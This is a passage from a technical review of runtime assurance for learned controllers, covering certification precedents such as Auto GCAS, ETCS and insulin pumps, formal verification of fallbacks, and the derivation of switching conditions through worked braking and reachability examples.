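LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose a way to approve such a system on light aircraft. The FAA sponsored the work but has not adopted it as policy. They borrow a measure from the systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system ÷ risk of collision without it.

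A ratio below one means the system makes flying safer overall, even if it occasionally causes a collision itself. On this basis, the system would be allowed to fail in about one in a thousand attempts to avoid terrain, although each failure would be catastrophic. The limits are stricter for false activations that create a danger of collision where there was none. These should occur no more than once in 10,000 flight hours near airports, or once in 100,000 en route. The software would need only level C.

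They justify the first figure by noting that the aircraft is about to crash when the fallback takes over, so a fallback that works 999 times in 1,000 is a great improvement. They caution that this reasoning applies only to systems that rescue an aircraft from a catastrophic situation, not to the failure rates of automated or autonomous systems in general.

They again use time to decide when an aircraft has reached that situation. Air Force test teams regard more than 8 seconds of margin as routine, less than 4 as medium risk and less than 2.5 as high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, they require a trusted automatic recovery system. LeClair and colleagues note that nobody has validated the accident probabilities attached to these bands, and that the bands suit alert test crews. They consider activation at 4 to 10 seconds acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot.

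### Speed supervision on European railways

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises a train's speed and overrules the driver if the train goes too fast. It can also supervise automatic driving. Passenger trains began to run this way in 2018 on the Thameslink route through central London, where a conventional program drives between stations while ETCS enforces the limits. Engineers develop ETCS to safety integrity level 4, the highest on the railway scale, so that the driving program does not have to meet that level.

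The specification names each stage of intervention. Where the permitted speed is 100 km/h, the driver gets a warning above 104 km/h. The system applies the service brake, which the driver uses for ordinary stops, above 105.5 km/h and the emergency brake above 107.5 km/h. The speed display changes colour as the train passes through these stages, ending at red. Drivers and inspectors can check each limit against a speedometer.

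When the train has to stop at a particular point, the limits become curves that fall with distance. Suppose a train travels at 144 km/h, or 40 metres per second, and its emergency brakes can slow it by 0.8 metres per second squared. Once they take hold, it needs

*v*²/2*a* = 40²/(2 × 0.8) = 1,000 metres

to stop. This is the calculation for the car and the wall again, with a weaker brake. If the emergency brakes take 4 seconds to act, the train covers another 160 metres first, so the system must command them at 1,160 metres. Allowing 3 seconds for the service brake to work before that point adds 120 metres. The specification then places the warning 2 seconds before the service brake limit and the permitted speed limit 4 seconds before it.

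| Limit | Distance from the stopping point at 144 km/h | Effect of passing it without slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted speed | 1,440 m | Display shows overspeed |
| Warning | 1,360 m | Warning sounds |
| Service brake intervention | 1,280 m | System applies the service brake |
| Emergency brake intervention | 1,160 m | System applies the emergency brake |

The braking figures here are invented, and a real calculation also allows for gradients, errors in measured speed and any acceleration before the brakes act. The system follows an equally definite rule for handing back control, releasing the service brake once the train is within the permitted speed. National settings determine whether the train must come to a standstill before the system releases the emergency brake.

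Independent bodies check the equipment against the European technical specifications, and the EU Agency for Railways or a national authority then authorises the train. Part of their evidence is the train maker's estimate of how far real braking may fall short of the nominal figure. The railway chooses how much confidence it wants in that estimate. A driver can tell from the four named limits what will happen, but the limits protect the train only if the braking estimate holds on a wet rail.

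### Safety layers in automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can make them unconscious. An insulin pump delivers a background dose that the user or a doctor has programmed. The simplest safety layer stops that dose when a sensor under the skin detects low glucose. Medtronic's MiniMed 530G, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013, lets the user choose a threshold between 60 and 90 milligrams per decilitre. If the user does not respond to its alarm, the pump stops delivery for up to two hours.

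The evidence included human trials. For three months in the largest trial, 247 people used either a pump with this function or a similar pump without it. The function reduced night-time exposure to low glucose, a measure that combines how low glucose falls and for how long, by 37.5 per cent. Long-term average glucose did not differ appreciably between the groups.

Later pumps act on predicted glucose. Tandem's Basal-IQ, from 2018, stops insulin if glucose is predicted to fall below 80 within 30 minutes or is already below 70, and restarts it when glucose begins to rise. As with Auto GCAS, the rule doesn't explain how the prediction is made, but a user can understand the rule without knowing that.

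Researchers at the University of Virginia went further and showed the risk as traffic lights. Green means that the safety layer is leaving the dose alone. Yellow means that it is reducing insulin and expects this to be enough. Red means that cutting insulin will not prevent low glucose, so the person should eat carbohydrate. Behind the colours is a continuous formula that multiplies the background dose by

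1/(1 + *kR*),

where *R* is a risk score that rises as predicted glucose falls, and *k* depends on the patient. At a score of zero the patient gets the full dose. If *k* is 1 and the score is 3, the dose falls to a quarter. Yellow therefore covers everything from a slight reduction to an almost complete stop. The colours tell patients whether they need to act, which is what they most need to know, but an auditor checking a dose would need the formula.

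In December 2019, when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the FDA created a category for controllers that work with pumps and sensors from different makers. The rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, covers devices that calculate doses automatically and command a pump to deliver them. Makers must supply clinical data that represent the intended users, test whether people can use the device safely, secure its communications and ensure that it records critical events. The main trial of Control-IQ followed 168 people for six months. Those who used it had their glucose in the target range 71 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent, while the comparison group stayed at 59 per cent.

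These requirements apply to the whole controller. A maker cannot satisfy them by showing only that the pump stops at 70, because a controller that doses badly above that level also harms the patient.

### Guidance for cars and machinery

Learned controllers in cars and factories have no comparable record of approvals, but guidance in those industries already discusses conventional safety functions placed over AI.

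UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, is an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and independent assessors examine it. The standard does not prescribe an architecture, so a developer may argue that a simple checker keeps a learned driver within safe limits. The developer must then support the claim that the checker recognises the dangerous situations and will not fail along with the driver.

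ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements two car standards, ISO 26262 on faults in electronics and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. It treats monitors and redundancy as useful measures within a larger body of evidence about data, training and testing. This position is closer to Brat and Pai's than to ASTM's.

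ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety across industries, including machinery. It first classifies AI by its role. AI may perform a safety function, help engineers develop one, or affect one indirectly from outside, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. Designers may also separate AI so that it has no effect on safety. The report then classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards suffice, additional methods could fill the gaps, or no known methods would.

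Suppose a factory robot has a learned motion planner and a conventional laser scanner that cuts the power when someone comes near. The planner does not perform the safety function, but if it often swings the arm towards people, the scanner has to cut the power more often. The report's classification includes this dependence, which would be missed by saying only that "the scanner handles safety". The report also describes monitors that switch to a conventional backup and supervisors that hold an AI system's output within fixed limits.

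ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a three-part technical specification with requirements, guidance and examples. European law gives machine makers another reason to keep the safety function conventional. From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

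### How far the precedents reach

Recent tests on a fighter bring the aviation precedents close to learned control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes a filter for human and AI pilots that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and acceleration, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. That is a demanding test, but a learned controller might test the filter differently, by issuing rapidly changing commands or failing on an unfamiliar input.

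The difference affects what a fallback should do when in doubt. Auto GCAS goes inactive if its data are unreliable, which is sensible because a qualified pilot is usually awake and flying the aircraft. If a fallback behind a learned controller did the same, the network would be in sole control just when nobody could check it. An applicant who copied the F-16's priorities would need some other protection for those periods.

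Trains and insulin pumps also have simpler fallbacks, because a train can stop and a pump can usually withhold insulin for a while without serious harm. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback needs a manoeuvre that works from wherever the learned controller has left it.

The readable rules are readable because they monitor only a few quantities. ETCS monitors speed and distance, which describe most of what it has to prevent, and a pump that guards against low glucose monitors the glucose reading and its trend. Auto GCAS can reduce a much larger calculation to one number, time left, because it guards against one hazard. A learned controller flying among other aircraft, in bad weather and with limited fuel, may need several such numbers, and an action that improves one can make another worse.

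The acceptable failure rate also depends on how often the fallback is used, as in the runway example. Pilots seldom need Auto GCAS, so one failure in a thousand rescues would cause few deaths. The same fallback would lose far more aircraft if it backed up a learned controller that often needed rescuing. The applicant can borrow the architecture and the style of wording from these precedents, but not the one-in-a-thousand figure.

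## Proving the fallback and mapping where it works

To verify a fallback, engineers have to show that it keeps the system safe from every state in which the monitor may hand over control. Proving that a braking program contains no errors and always applies full braking when called is not enough. The car in the first section would still hit the wall if the monitor called the program when the car was 5 metres away and moving at 4 metres per second. The proof therefore has to cover the monitor and the fallback together, and a new trigger threshold can invalidate it even if nobody changes the fallback.

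Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, turn this requirement into a test for each command from the learned controller. The monitor may pass a command only if the system will still be within its safety limits afterwards and the fallback will still be able to take over. Suppose a fixed calculation applies this test to every state the system might be in, and the learned controller has no other route to the actuators. They then prove that

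probability of breaking the safety limits ≤ Γ + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the system's true state ever lies outside the monitor's estimated range, and η is the chance that the safety proof for the fallback does not hold in operation. The learned controller does not appear in the sum, so a developer can replace it without changing the bound.

In the runway example, by contrast, the accident rate rose when the fallback had to take over from a retrained network more often. The two results are compatible because η has to hold for the worst possible learned controller, including one that constantly needs the fallback. If a test shows that the fallback fails once in 100,000 uses, finding a value for η also requires a limit on how often the fallback will be used.

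### Mapping coverage

Few fallbacks work everywhere, so the applicant also has to map where each one works. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ASTM's procedure as it stood during the vote on the 2021 edition. The applicant first writes down the limits within which the learned controller is meant to operate, using whatever dimensions suit it, such as speed, a camera's field of view or a sensor's range.

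The applicant then checks whether each operating point in that range has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and call a suitable fallback, and a fallback that can keep the system safe there. If either is missing, the applicant has to develop it or forbid operation at that point. The learned controller may operate only in the range that remains.

If the monitor uses satellite navigation and the fallback steers by the runway's radio beam, part of such a map for the runway system might look like this. The entries are invented.

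| Operating point | Monitor | Fallback | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry runway with a radio beam | Works | Works | Permit |
| Same runway, satellite signal jammed | Missing | Works | Add a monitor that uses other sensors, or forbid |
| Dry runway without a radio beam | Works | Missing | Add another fallback, or forbid |
| Icy runway with a radio beam, strong crosswind | Works | Not proved safe | Extend the proof, or forbid |

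The designer chooses the dimensions, so the map cannot show a gap in a dimension the designer overlooked. If the applicant had listed speed and lighting but not grip, the icy runway would not have appeared on the map. Adding dimensions soon makes the map too large to check point by point, since five dimensions with ten values each give 100,000 operating points.

A monitor may also be present at a point and still be unable to do its job. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for cases in which two conditions look alike to the sensors but require different decisions:

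α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the runway example, α is the chance that the monitor passes a command on ice, where the command is dangerous, β is the chance that it rejects the same command on a dry runway, where the command is safe, and δ measures how well the sensors can tell the two surfaces apart. If the sensors cannot tell them apart at all, δ is zero, and a monitor that passes the command on ice at most 1 per cent of the time must reject it on a dry runway at least 99 per cent of the time. A better monitor cannot remove this ambiguity, but the designer can exclude icy runways, allow only commands that are safe on both surfaces, or hand over to a fallback that is safe on both.

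### A machine-checked proof of automatic braking

A mathematical proof can cover a whole region of operating points at once. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes a general proof that NASA researchers built in PVS, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. They model a system that checks a condition *M* at least once every τ seconds. While *M* is true, the learned controller drives. When a check finds *M* false, the fallback takes over. They want to guarantee a property *S*, for example that a car never comes too close to a wall.

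The proof links the two controllers through a handover condition, *G*. Slagel and colleagues proved that *S* always holds if an applicant can show three things:

1. At the start, *S* is true, and so is either *M* or *G*.
2. If the system is safe, *S* stays true while the learned controller drives between checks, and *G* is true whenever *M* is false.
3. From any state in which *G* is true, the fallback keeps *S* true for as long as it runs.

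Verifying the fallback means proving the third item. The second item ensures that the monitor calls the fallback only from states that this proof covers. An applicant who changes the vehicle or the fallback has to prove these items again, but not the general rule.

The example is a car that starts from rest and must stop before a line some distance in front of a wall. The learned controller is a black box, and the proof assumes only that it cannot accelerate the car faster than a fixed rate. The fallback brakes at that same rate. A car that accelerates at the full rate for half the available distance can therefore stop within the other half.

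Suppose the rate is 1 metre per second squared and the line is 16 metres from the start. At the halfway point the car can be going at most 4 metres per second, and full braking from that speed takes exactly the remaining 8 metres. *G* therefore requires the car to be in the first half and going at most 4 metres per second.

The monitor has to call the fallback before the car reaches 8 metres, because the car might pass that point just after a check. If the checks are half a second apart, the monitor has to act once the car has gone more than 6.125 metres, since at full acceleration the car covers the other 1.875 metres in half a second. The general method for setting such thresholds is part of deriving the switching condition.

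The interval between checks also has an upper limit, which Slagel and colleagues state in their conference slides. In this example the limit is 4 seconds, and at that interval the monitor would have to call the fallback as soon as the car moved. They did not discover that they needed a limit until they attempted the proof, and a simulation with frequent checks might never have revealed it.

A certifier can let PVS check the individual proof steps and concentrate on the assumptions. The proof assumes that the checks arrive on time, the measurements of position and speed are exact, and the brakes deliver their full rate immediately. On a wet road that halved the braking, the car would cross the line at about 2.8 metres per second, even though the proof would still be mathematically correct. The printed model also does not end the braking when the car stops, so the modelled car would start to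 reverse. The proof still holds in that case because *S* concerns only the wall in front.

### Fallbacks for vehicles that cannot simply stop

The braking proof does not specify when the learned controller gets control back. A second paper from the same NASA team, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), adds a rule that *M* must be true whenever the fallback hands back control. The team applies its rules to three drone problems. In one, a drone keeps its distance from another in front, and in another it moves sideways to avoid an oncoming aircraft. The third concerns a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep moving to stay in the air.

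The learned controller may fly this drone anywhere inside a circle. Around the circle is a warning ring, and when the monitor finds the drone there, the fallback turns it anticlockwise until it points at the centre and then flies it straight there. The ring must be at least

*d* + 2*R*

wide, where *d* is the furthest the drone can fly between checks and *R* is its largest turning radius. A drone flying at 20 metres per second, turning at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second and checked every half second needs a ring 210 metres wide.

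The inner circle has a minimum size too, because the drone's turn may loop around the centre of a circle that is too small, leaving no straight path from the turn to the centre. If the drone's top speeds along the two map directions are 12 and 16 metres per second, the inner radius must exceed 280 metres. The whole site must then be almost a kilometre across, and smaller sites are not covered.

The model ignores height and wind. With the figures above, half a turn takes about 16 seconds, during which a steady wind of 10 metres per second would carry the drone nearly 160 metres. The fallback also only postpones the problem of ending the flight. At the centre, either the learned controller resumes or the operation ends, and ending it safely requires a landing that this proof does not cover.

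Ending the flight immediately, as the German cargo drone does at its geofence, would be dangerous over a town. Even a car cannot always stop safely where it is, since it may be in a tunnel or a fast lane. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) formally verifies the part of an automated car that manages its safe stop.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

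If one fallback covers only part of the range, a designer can add others, but someone must then prove that the system chooses correctly among them. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Their two fallbacks use the same steering rule with different settings. The slower one, at 1 metre per second, can recover from more positions, while the faster one, at 1.5 metres per second, usually recovers sooner.

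Before the robot moved, the team mapped where each fallback would work. A program divided the combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells. For each cell, and for each narrow range of path curvature, it calculated a region enclosing every course the robot could take under the fallback. A cell counted as safe if all those courses stayed within 1 metre of the path and, within 3.5 seconds, reached a central zone where the team had proved that errors shrink. Otherwise the program split the cell and tried again, up to a set limit. Mapping each fallback took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

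While the robot drives, the monitor estimates how sharply the path will bend during a recovery and uses only the maps for those bends. This makes the safety envelope larger than one that allows for every possible bend. The monitor also predicts where the learned controller's command will take the robot. If the map of at least one fallback includes that position, the monitor allows the command. If none does, the fallback that qualified most recently takes over, and it may later hand over to the faster one.

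In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the maps, the robot never went more than 0.98 metres from the path, even though the team reversed the robot's steering for three seconds in each run. The monitor had to predict only one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds. With both fallbacks available, the main controller kept control until the robot was slightly farther from the path, at an average of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one or the other.

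The physical robot did much worse with the same short prediction. These are its largest deviations, in metres, on circular paths with three different curvatures:

| Prediction | Slower fallback alone | Faster fallback alone | Both fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The maps were correct for the modelled robot, but the model left out wheel slip and delay. Jäger and colleagues compensated by choosing a longer prediction by trial, and they suggest including such effects in the offline calculation instead. With a half-second prediction, each fallback kept the robot within its limit when used alone, but the pair broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when the robot switched directly to the faster fallback. An applicant with several fallbacks therefore has to test switching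 between them as well as each one separately.

The estimate of how sharply the path bends also becomes safety-critical. The monitor calculates it by fitting a circle to nearby points on the planned path. Using many points reduces noise but can make a sharp bend seem gentle, and the monitor may then use a map that does not apply to the actual bend.

Only the final test used a learned controller, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban track, with a 0.6-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path and needed about one short intervention per run. These results are encouraging, but three runs are far too few to support a safety claim.

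### Faults that disable both controllers

A single fault can disable both the monitor and the fallback, even at a point where the coverage map lists each as working. If the learned controller and the fallback steer by the same camera, low sun can leave both without guidance at once. The fallback in the runway example uses a radio beam for this reason.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) examine which outputs of a learned system a car's safety layer may use. The safety layer detects obstacles with a laser scanner and conventional software, and brakes if the learned obstacle detector misses one. They prove that the safety layer must not use any function that feeds the learned detector, because a fault in that function could cause errors in both detectors.

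Bansal and colleagues do allow the safety layer to use a learned lane detector, which does not feed the obstacle detector. The safety layer can then brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, ease off for those in the next lane and ignore the rest. But in their simulated car, the same network produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensors, so the two functions can fail together even if a diagram shows them on separate branches. The team also assumes that the sensors never fail. If the network misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane boundary, the safety layer may fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee excludes this case.

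Adding identical copies of a fallback doesn't help against a design error, because every copy contains it. *GURU* reports that in digital control systems for nuclear plants, the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) applies this defence to an aircraft that taxis using a neural network and a camera. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, one each from satellite navigation, image processing and inertial sensors. They are not fully independent, because the image monitor can reset the satellite monitor's position and the inertial monitor takes its starting point from one of the other two. A wrong estimate could therefore spread between monitors. Testing is needed to determine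 how much these links raise the failure rate.

A fallback may also be unavailable when the monitor calls it. The radio beam may be off, or a human safety pilot, whom some test programmes use as the final fallback, may be looking elsewhere. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the working group discussed having the monitor consider each fallback's availability and integrity, but left this out of the requirements as too prescriptive. ASTM requires a fallback to have an output ready, but that output is useless if the signal it depends on is lost. The applicant should therefore add an availability check and decide what happens when the check fails.

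Other fallbacks work only in part of the range. Bansal and colleagues can guarantee detection of a distant obstacle only if it is tall enough, so the car must be close to a low obstacle before detection is guaranteed. This limits the speed at which the car is guaranteed to stop in time. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary, although it still holds if they are moving away. It doesn't cover a car driving above the speed limit this sets, or one with a pedestrian crossing in front of it.

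### Whether the fallback is any easier to build

A trustworthy fallback may be as hard to build as a trustworthy learned controller. Cofer asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, warn that choosing among several monitors and fallbacks under uncertainty may itself require a complex function, perhaps a learned one. Assuring the system would then be at least as hard as assuring the original controller.

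Fenn and colleagues also point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned. For a function at level A, current processes require the monitor to detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and they doubt that this is feasible. An applicant also cannot use the monitor to justify a lower assurance level for the learned function if the applicant has already taken that credit elsewhere in the design.

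The usual reply is that the fallback only has to be safe, not fast, comfortable or efficient, so it can be much simpler than the learned controller. In Cofer's taxiing system, the fallback slows or stops the aircraft. When the team deliberately used a network in the afternoon that had been trained only on morning images, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe, without having to steer as well as a good network would.

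MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) makes a related argument for self-driving cars. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so a small trusted program can check a plan that a complicated program has produced. Zheng and colleagues likewise see verified safety envelopes as a practical complement to design-time evidence.

The reply is convincing when a safe state is nearby and easy to recognise, but weaker when stopping creates a new danger. An aircraft that halts on a runway may be in the way of another that is landing, and Cofer lists minimising unnecessary stops among the system's safety requirements. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, but including that option makes the fallback more complicated.

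Fenn and colleagues note that whether a limited "limp home" fallback is acceptable depends on how often it will be in control. If a network performs badly every night, the aircraft will spend much of the night on its fallback, so the fallback must be good enough for routine operation.

The reply fails when staying safe requires the ability that only the learned controller has. The MIT project's checks may be simple, but they would depend on perception as sophisticated as the main controller's. Similarly, if an aircraft has to land without a radio beam or other trusted guidance, its fallback must find the runway from images, the task that led the developer to use a network. Unless someone can verify another way to do it, ASTM's procedure forbids the operation. An applicant can therefore use a learned controller to fly better than a conventional one, but only where a conventional one could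 already keep the aircraft safe.

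## Deriving the switching condition

Once engineers know which states a fallback can recover from, they have to work out when the monitor must trigger it so that the system is still in one of those states when the fallback takes effect. For a vehicle that only has to stop, they can calculate this timing by hand. For aircraft or power networks, the reasoning is the same, but a computer has to do most of the calculation.

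### A braking distance by hand

Suppose a learned controller drives a baggage vehicle across an airport at 15 metres per second, straight towards a parked aircraft. The fallback brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Half a second passes between the trigger and the start of braking, and the measured distance to the aircraft may be wrong by up to 2 metres. These figures are invented.

The obvious calculation adds three distances. The vehicle covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres during the delay, needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to brake, and may be 2 metres closer than it appears:

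7.5 + 37.5 + 2 = 47.0 m.

This assumes that the speed stays constant during the delay. But the learned controller is still driving during that half second, and nobody has verified what it will do. If it can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 metres per second before the brakes act. Braking from that speed takes 16²/(2 × 3) = 42.67 metres, so the monitor has to trigger at

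7.75 + 42.67 + 2 = 52.4 m.

The assumption makes the switching distance 5.4 metres too short. If the monitor triggered at 47.0 metres, the vehicle could hit the aircraft at 5.7 metres per second, or about 20 km/h, even with its brakes and sensors working as specified.

For any speed *v*, the monitor must trigger when the measured distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) + *e*,

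where *T* is the delay, *a* the greatest acceleration the learned controller can command, *b* the braking rate and *e* the position error. Someone has to justify each of these values. If a wet surface cuts the braking rate to 2 metres per second squared, the trigger distance grows to almost 74 metres. A speedometer that reads half a metre per second too low adds about 3 metres. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, and the half-second delay does not include the wait for the next check, that adds another 2.7 metres.

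### The envelope and the threshold

At 15 metres per second, the safety envelope for full braking ends 37.5 metres from the aircraft. The trigger threshold lies 14.9 metres inside it, which leaves room for the delay, the possible acceleration and the position error.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the envelope from a larger "constraint set", which contains every state that does not yet break the safety rule, including states where a collision is already unavoidable. The envelope also depends on the fallback. If the designer limits braking to 2 metres per second squared to keep the luggage from falling off, the envelope at 15 metres per second ends 56 metres from the aircraft instead of 37.5. The viability kernel is the largest envelope that any permitted control could achieve. Designers often use a smaller envelope that they can prove is safe, even though it causes some needless interventions.

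### Returning control

Under the simplest return rule, the learned controller regains control as soon as the vehicle is beyond the trigger distance again. Suppose the monitor triggers at 52.4 metres, the learned controller holds a steady speed during the delay, and the position reading is exact. As the fallback slows the vehicle, the trigger distance shrinks. When the vehicle has slowed to 6 metres per second, it is 13.4 metres from the aircraft, which is beyond the shorter trigger distance, so the learned controller resumes. If that controller still commands forward motion, the monitor triggers again almost immediately, and the vehicle approaches the aircraft in a series of jerks.

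Designers prevent this jerking by leaving a gap, called hysteresis, between the trigger distance and the return distance. A wider gap can leave the vehicle stranded. If the return rule requires 10 metres more than the trigger distance, the vehicle in this example stops 7.4 metres from the aircraft, and the fallback holds it there until the aircraft moves or a person intervenes.

A gap can also be set in time. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, return control when

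*h* ≥ *m* × η × |d*h*/d*t*|,

where *h* is the safety margin, η the time between checks and *m* a number of checks greater than one. At its present rate of change, the margin would then last for at least *m* more checks. They also require the system to be far enough from its operating limits to stay within them for that long. The rule is only a rule of thumb, which they consider acceptable because returning control too early does not make the system unsafe. The trigger still works and will call the fallback again.

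Jäger and colleagues return control to their delivery robot's main controller once the robot is well inside the central zone where errors shrink. The condition is *V* ≤ α*c*, where *V* combines the sideways and heading errors, *c* marks the edge of the zone and α is a fraction that sets how far inside that edge the robot must be. In simulations, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 made no systematic difference. The zone already lay well inside the safety envelope, so the robot had a safety margin even when α was 1.

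### What the condition must guarantee

For systems too complicated to solve by hand, Damare and colleagues apply the two-part test from the previous section to the interval between one check and the next. A command may pass only if the system will stay safe until the next check and the fallback can still recover it then. They prove that a system that starts in a recoverable state and follows this rule stays safe indefinitely. A monitor may also reject commands that pass both parts, which reduces performance but not safety. In practice, engineers usually calculate a cautious approximation of this rule.

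Some designs omit the second part. They predict where the learned controller will take the system over a fixed period and switch only if the prediction includes an unsafe state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a small counterexample showing that this can fail. In the airport example, when the vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and is 30 metres from the aircraft, a monitor that looks one second ahead finds no collision and lets it continue, although braking can no longer prevent one. A longer prediction would help this vehicle, but for any fixed period there is a possible system that becomes unrecoverable before the prediction includes an unsafe state.

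Miller and colleagues also found failures in simulation. They tested two switches on three versions of a cruise-control test. The switch that relied on simulated predictions let the following car get too close in two versions, and the switch that used reachability analysis did so in one. They say the counterexample makes such failures unsurprising. But they also say the cruise-control tests used the set of recoverable states, which should have prevented a failure under reachability analysis if the car started inside that set. They do not reconcile the two statements.

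### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach within a given time, rather than one predicted path. Suppose the airport vehicle's learned controller can command anything from full braking to an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. After half a second, the vehicle will have moved 7.125 to 7.75 metres and will be travelling at 13.5 to 16 metres per second. If the fallback can stop the vehicle from every state in that range, the monitor lets the learned controller continue. The worst case is 7.75 metres and 16 metres per second, which gives the 52.4-metre threshold again. The program finds the hidden acceleration automatically if someone has entered the correct limits.

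The range of distances and speeds forms a box that includes some impossible combinations, such as covering 7.75 metres while slowing to 13.5 metres per second. These extra states do no harm here because the worst corner of the box is possible. On a curved path, however, a program that draws a new box at every step keeps adding impossible states, and the predicted region grows until the monitor triggers much too early. Jäger and colleagues call this the wrapping effect and reduce it by enclosing the states in curved shapes, which take longer to compute.

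Engineers can do the calculation before operation and store the result, or do it while the system runs. In a run-time version from Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor predicts the state *x*′ that the learned controller's command would produce and then simulates the fallback from there for *N* steps. Writing φ(*i*; *x*′) for the state after *i* steps, it accepts the command only if

φ(*i*; *x*′) is in the constraint set for *i* = 0, …, *N* − 1, and φ(*N*; *x*′) is in the backup set.

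The backup set is a small set of states that the fallback can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still at a safe distance. Because the simulation ends in this set, a finite calculation can establish permanent safety. A single simulated path relies on an exact model, so an uncertain system needs a reachable set instead. The monitor also tests only sampled moments, so it could miss a brief violation between them.

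A monitor that works at run time can take account of current conditions. Zheng and colleagues describe real-time reachability as a concrete basis for Simplex switching within the available computing time. They cite RusTReach, which combines real-time reachability with a learned navigation policy and symbolic planning. Because a monitor cannot use a late answer, every calculation must finish on time, which is difficult to guarantee.

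Jäger and colleagues avoid most of the run-time work by using their stored maps. In 81,749 decisions on the physical robot, which has a control period of 50 milliseconds, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most. They have not yet explained why the maximum is so much larger than the average, and these measurements do not prove that the monitor will never take longer.

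Instead of a formula, this method produces a region made of hundreds of cells, or just a yes or no for each command.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate replaces the map with a single function, *h*, that is negative in every unsafe state and never goes from positive to negative while the fallback is in control. If engineers can find such a function, the fallback can keep the system safe when it takes over in any state where *h* is positive. The filter in the first section used a similar function to adjust commands, but a Simplex monitor uses *h* to decide when to switch.

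Damare and colleagues derive the switching condition from the certificate automatically. They estimate what *h* will be one time step ahead if the learned controller's command *u* goes through, using a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the current value and its rates of change. They then subtract λ, the largest error that the estimate could contain. The monitor switches if

*ĥ*(*x*, *u*) − λ(*u*) ≤ 0,

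where *ĥ* is the estimate. It also switches if the system is close enough to its operating limits to cross them within one step, because the calculation of λ assumes that it stays within them.

For the airport vehicle, a suitable certificate is *h* = 6*d* − *v*², which is zero when the remaining distance equals the braking distance. At 15 metres per second, with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, *h* falls by 150 per second. With the half-second delay as one time step, the simplest estimate is a drop of 75, with an error of at most 2.5. The monitor must therefore switch when *h* is 77.5 or less, which is a distance of 50.4 metres at this speed. Adding the 2-metre position error gives 52.4 metres.

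The switching condition depends on the learned controller's command. If the command is to hold a steady speed, the same calculation gives 47.0 metres. The shorter distance was wrong only because the first calculation assumed a steady speed without checking the command. If a monitor reads each command, and the command is guaranteed not to change for the next half second, the monitor can safely let a cruising vehicle get closer than an accelerating one.

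Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. They aimed to keep the voltage from the solar panels within 3 per cent of 480 volts. To see how early the monitor switched, they used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the fallback at 492.1 volts on average, about three steps of 3.2 milliseconds each before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit.

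A neural network trained for the task never triggered the switch in its main performance tests, which used 100 starting states. It settled the voltage in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the fallback. During training, the network received a large penalty for any command that would trigger the switch. Designers of other systems could train with the same kind of penalty to reduce how often they need the fallback.

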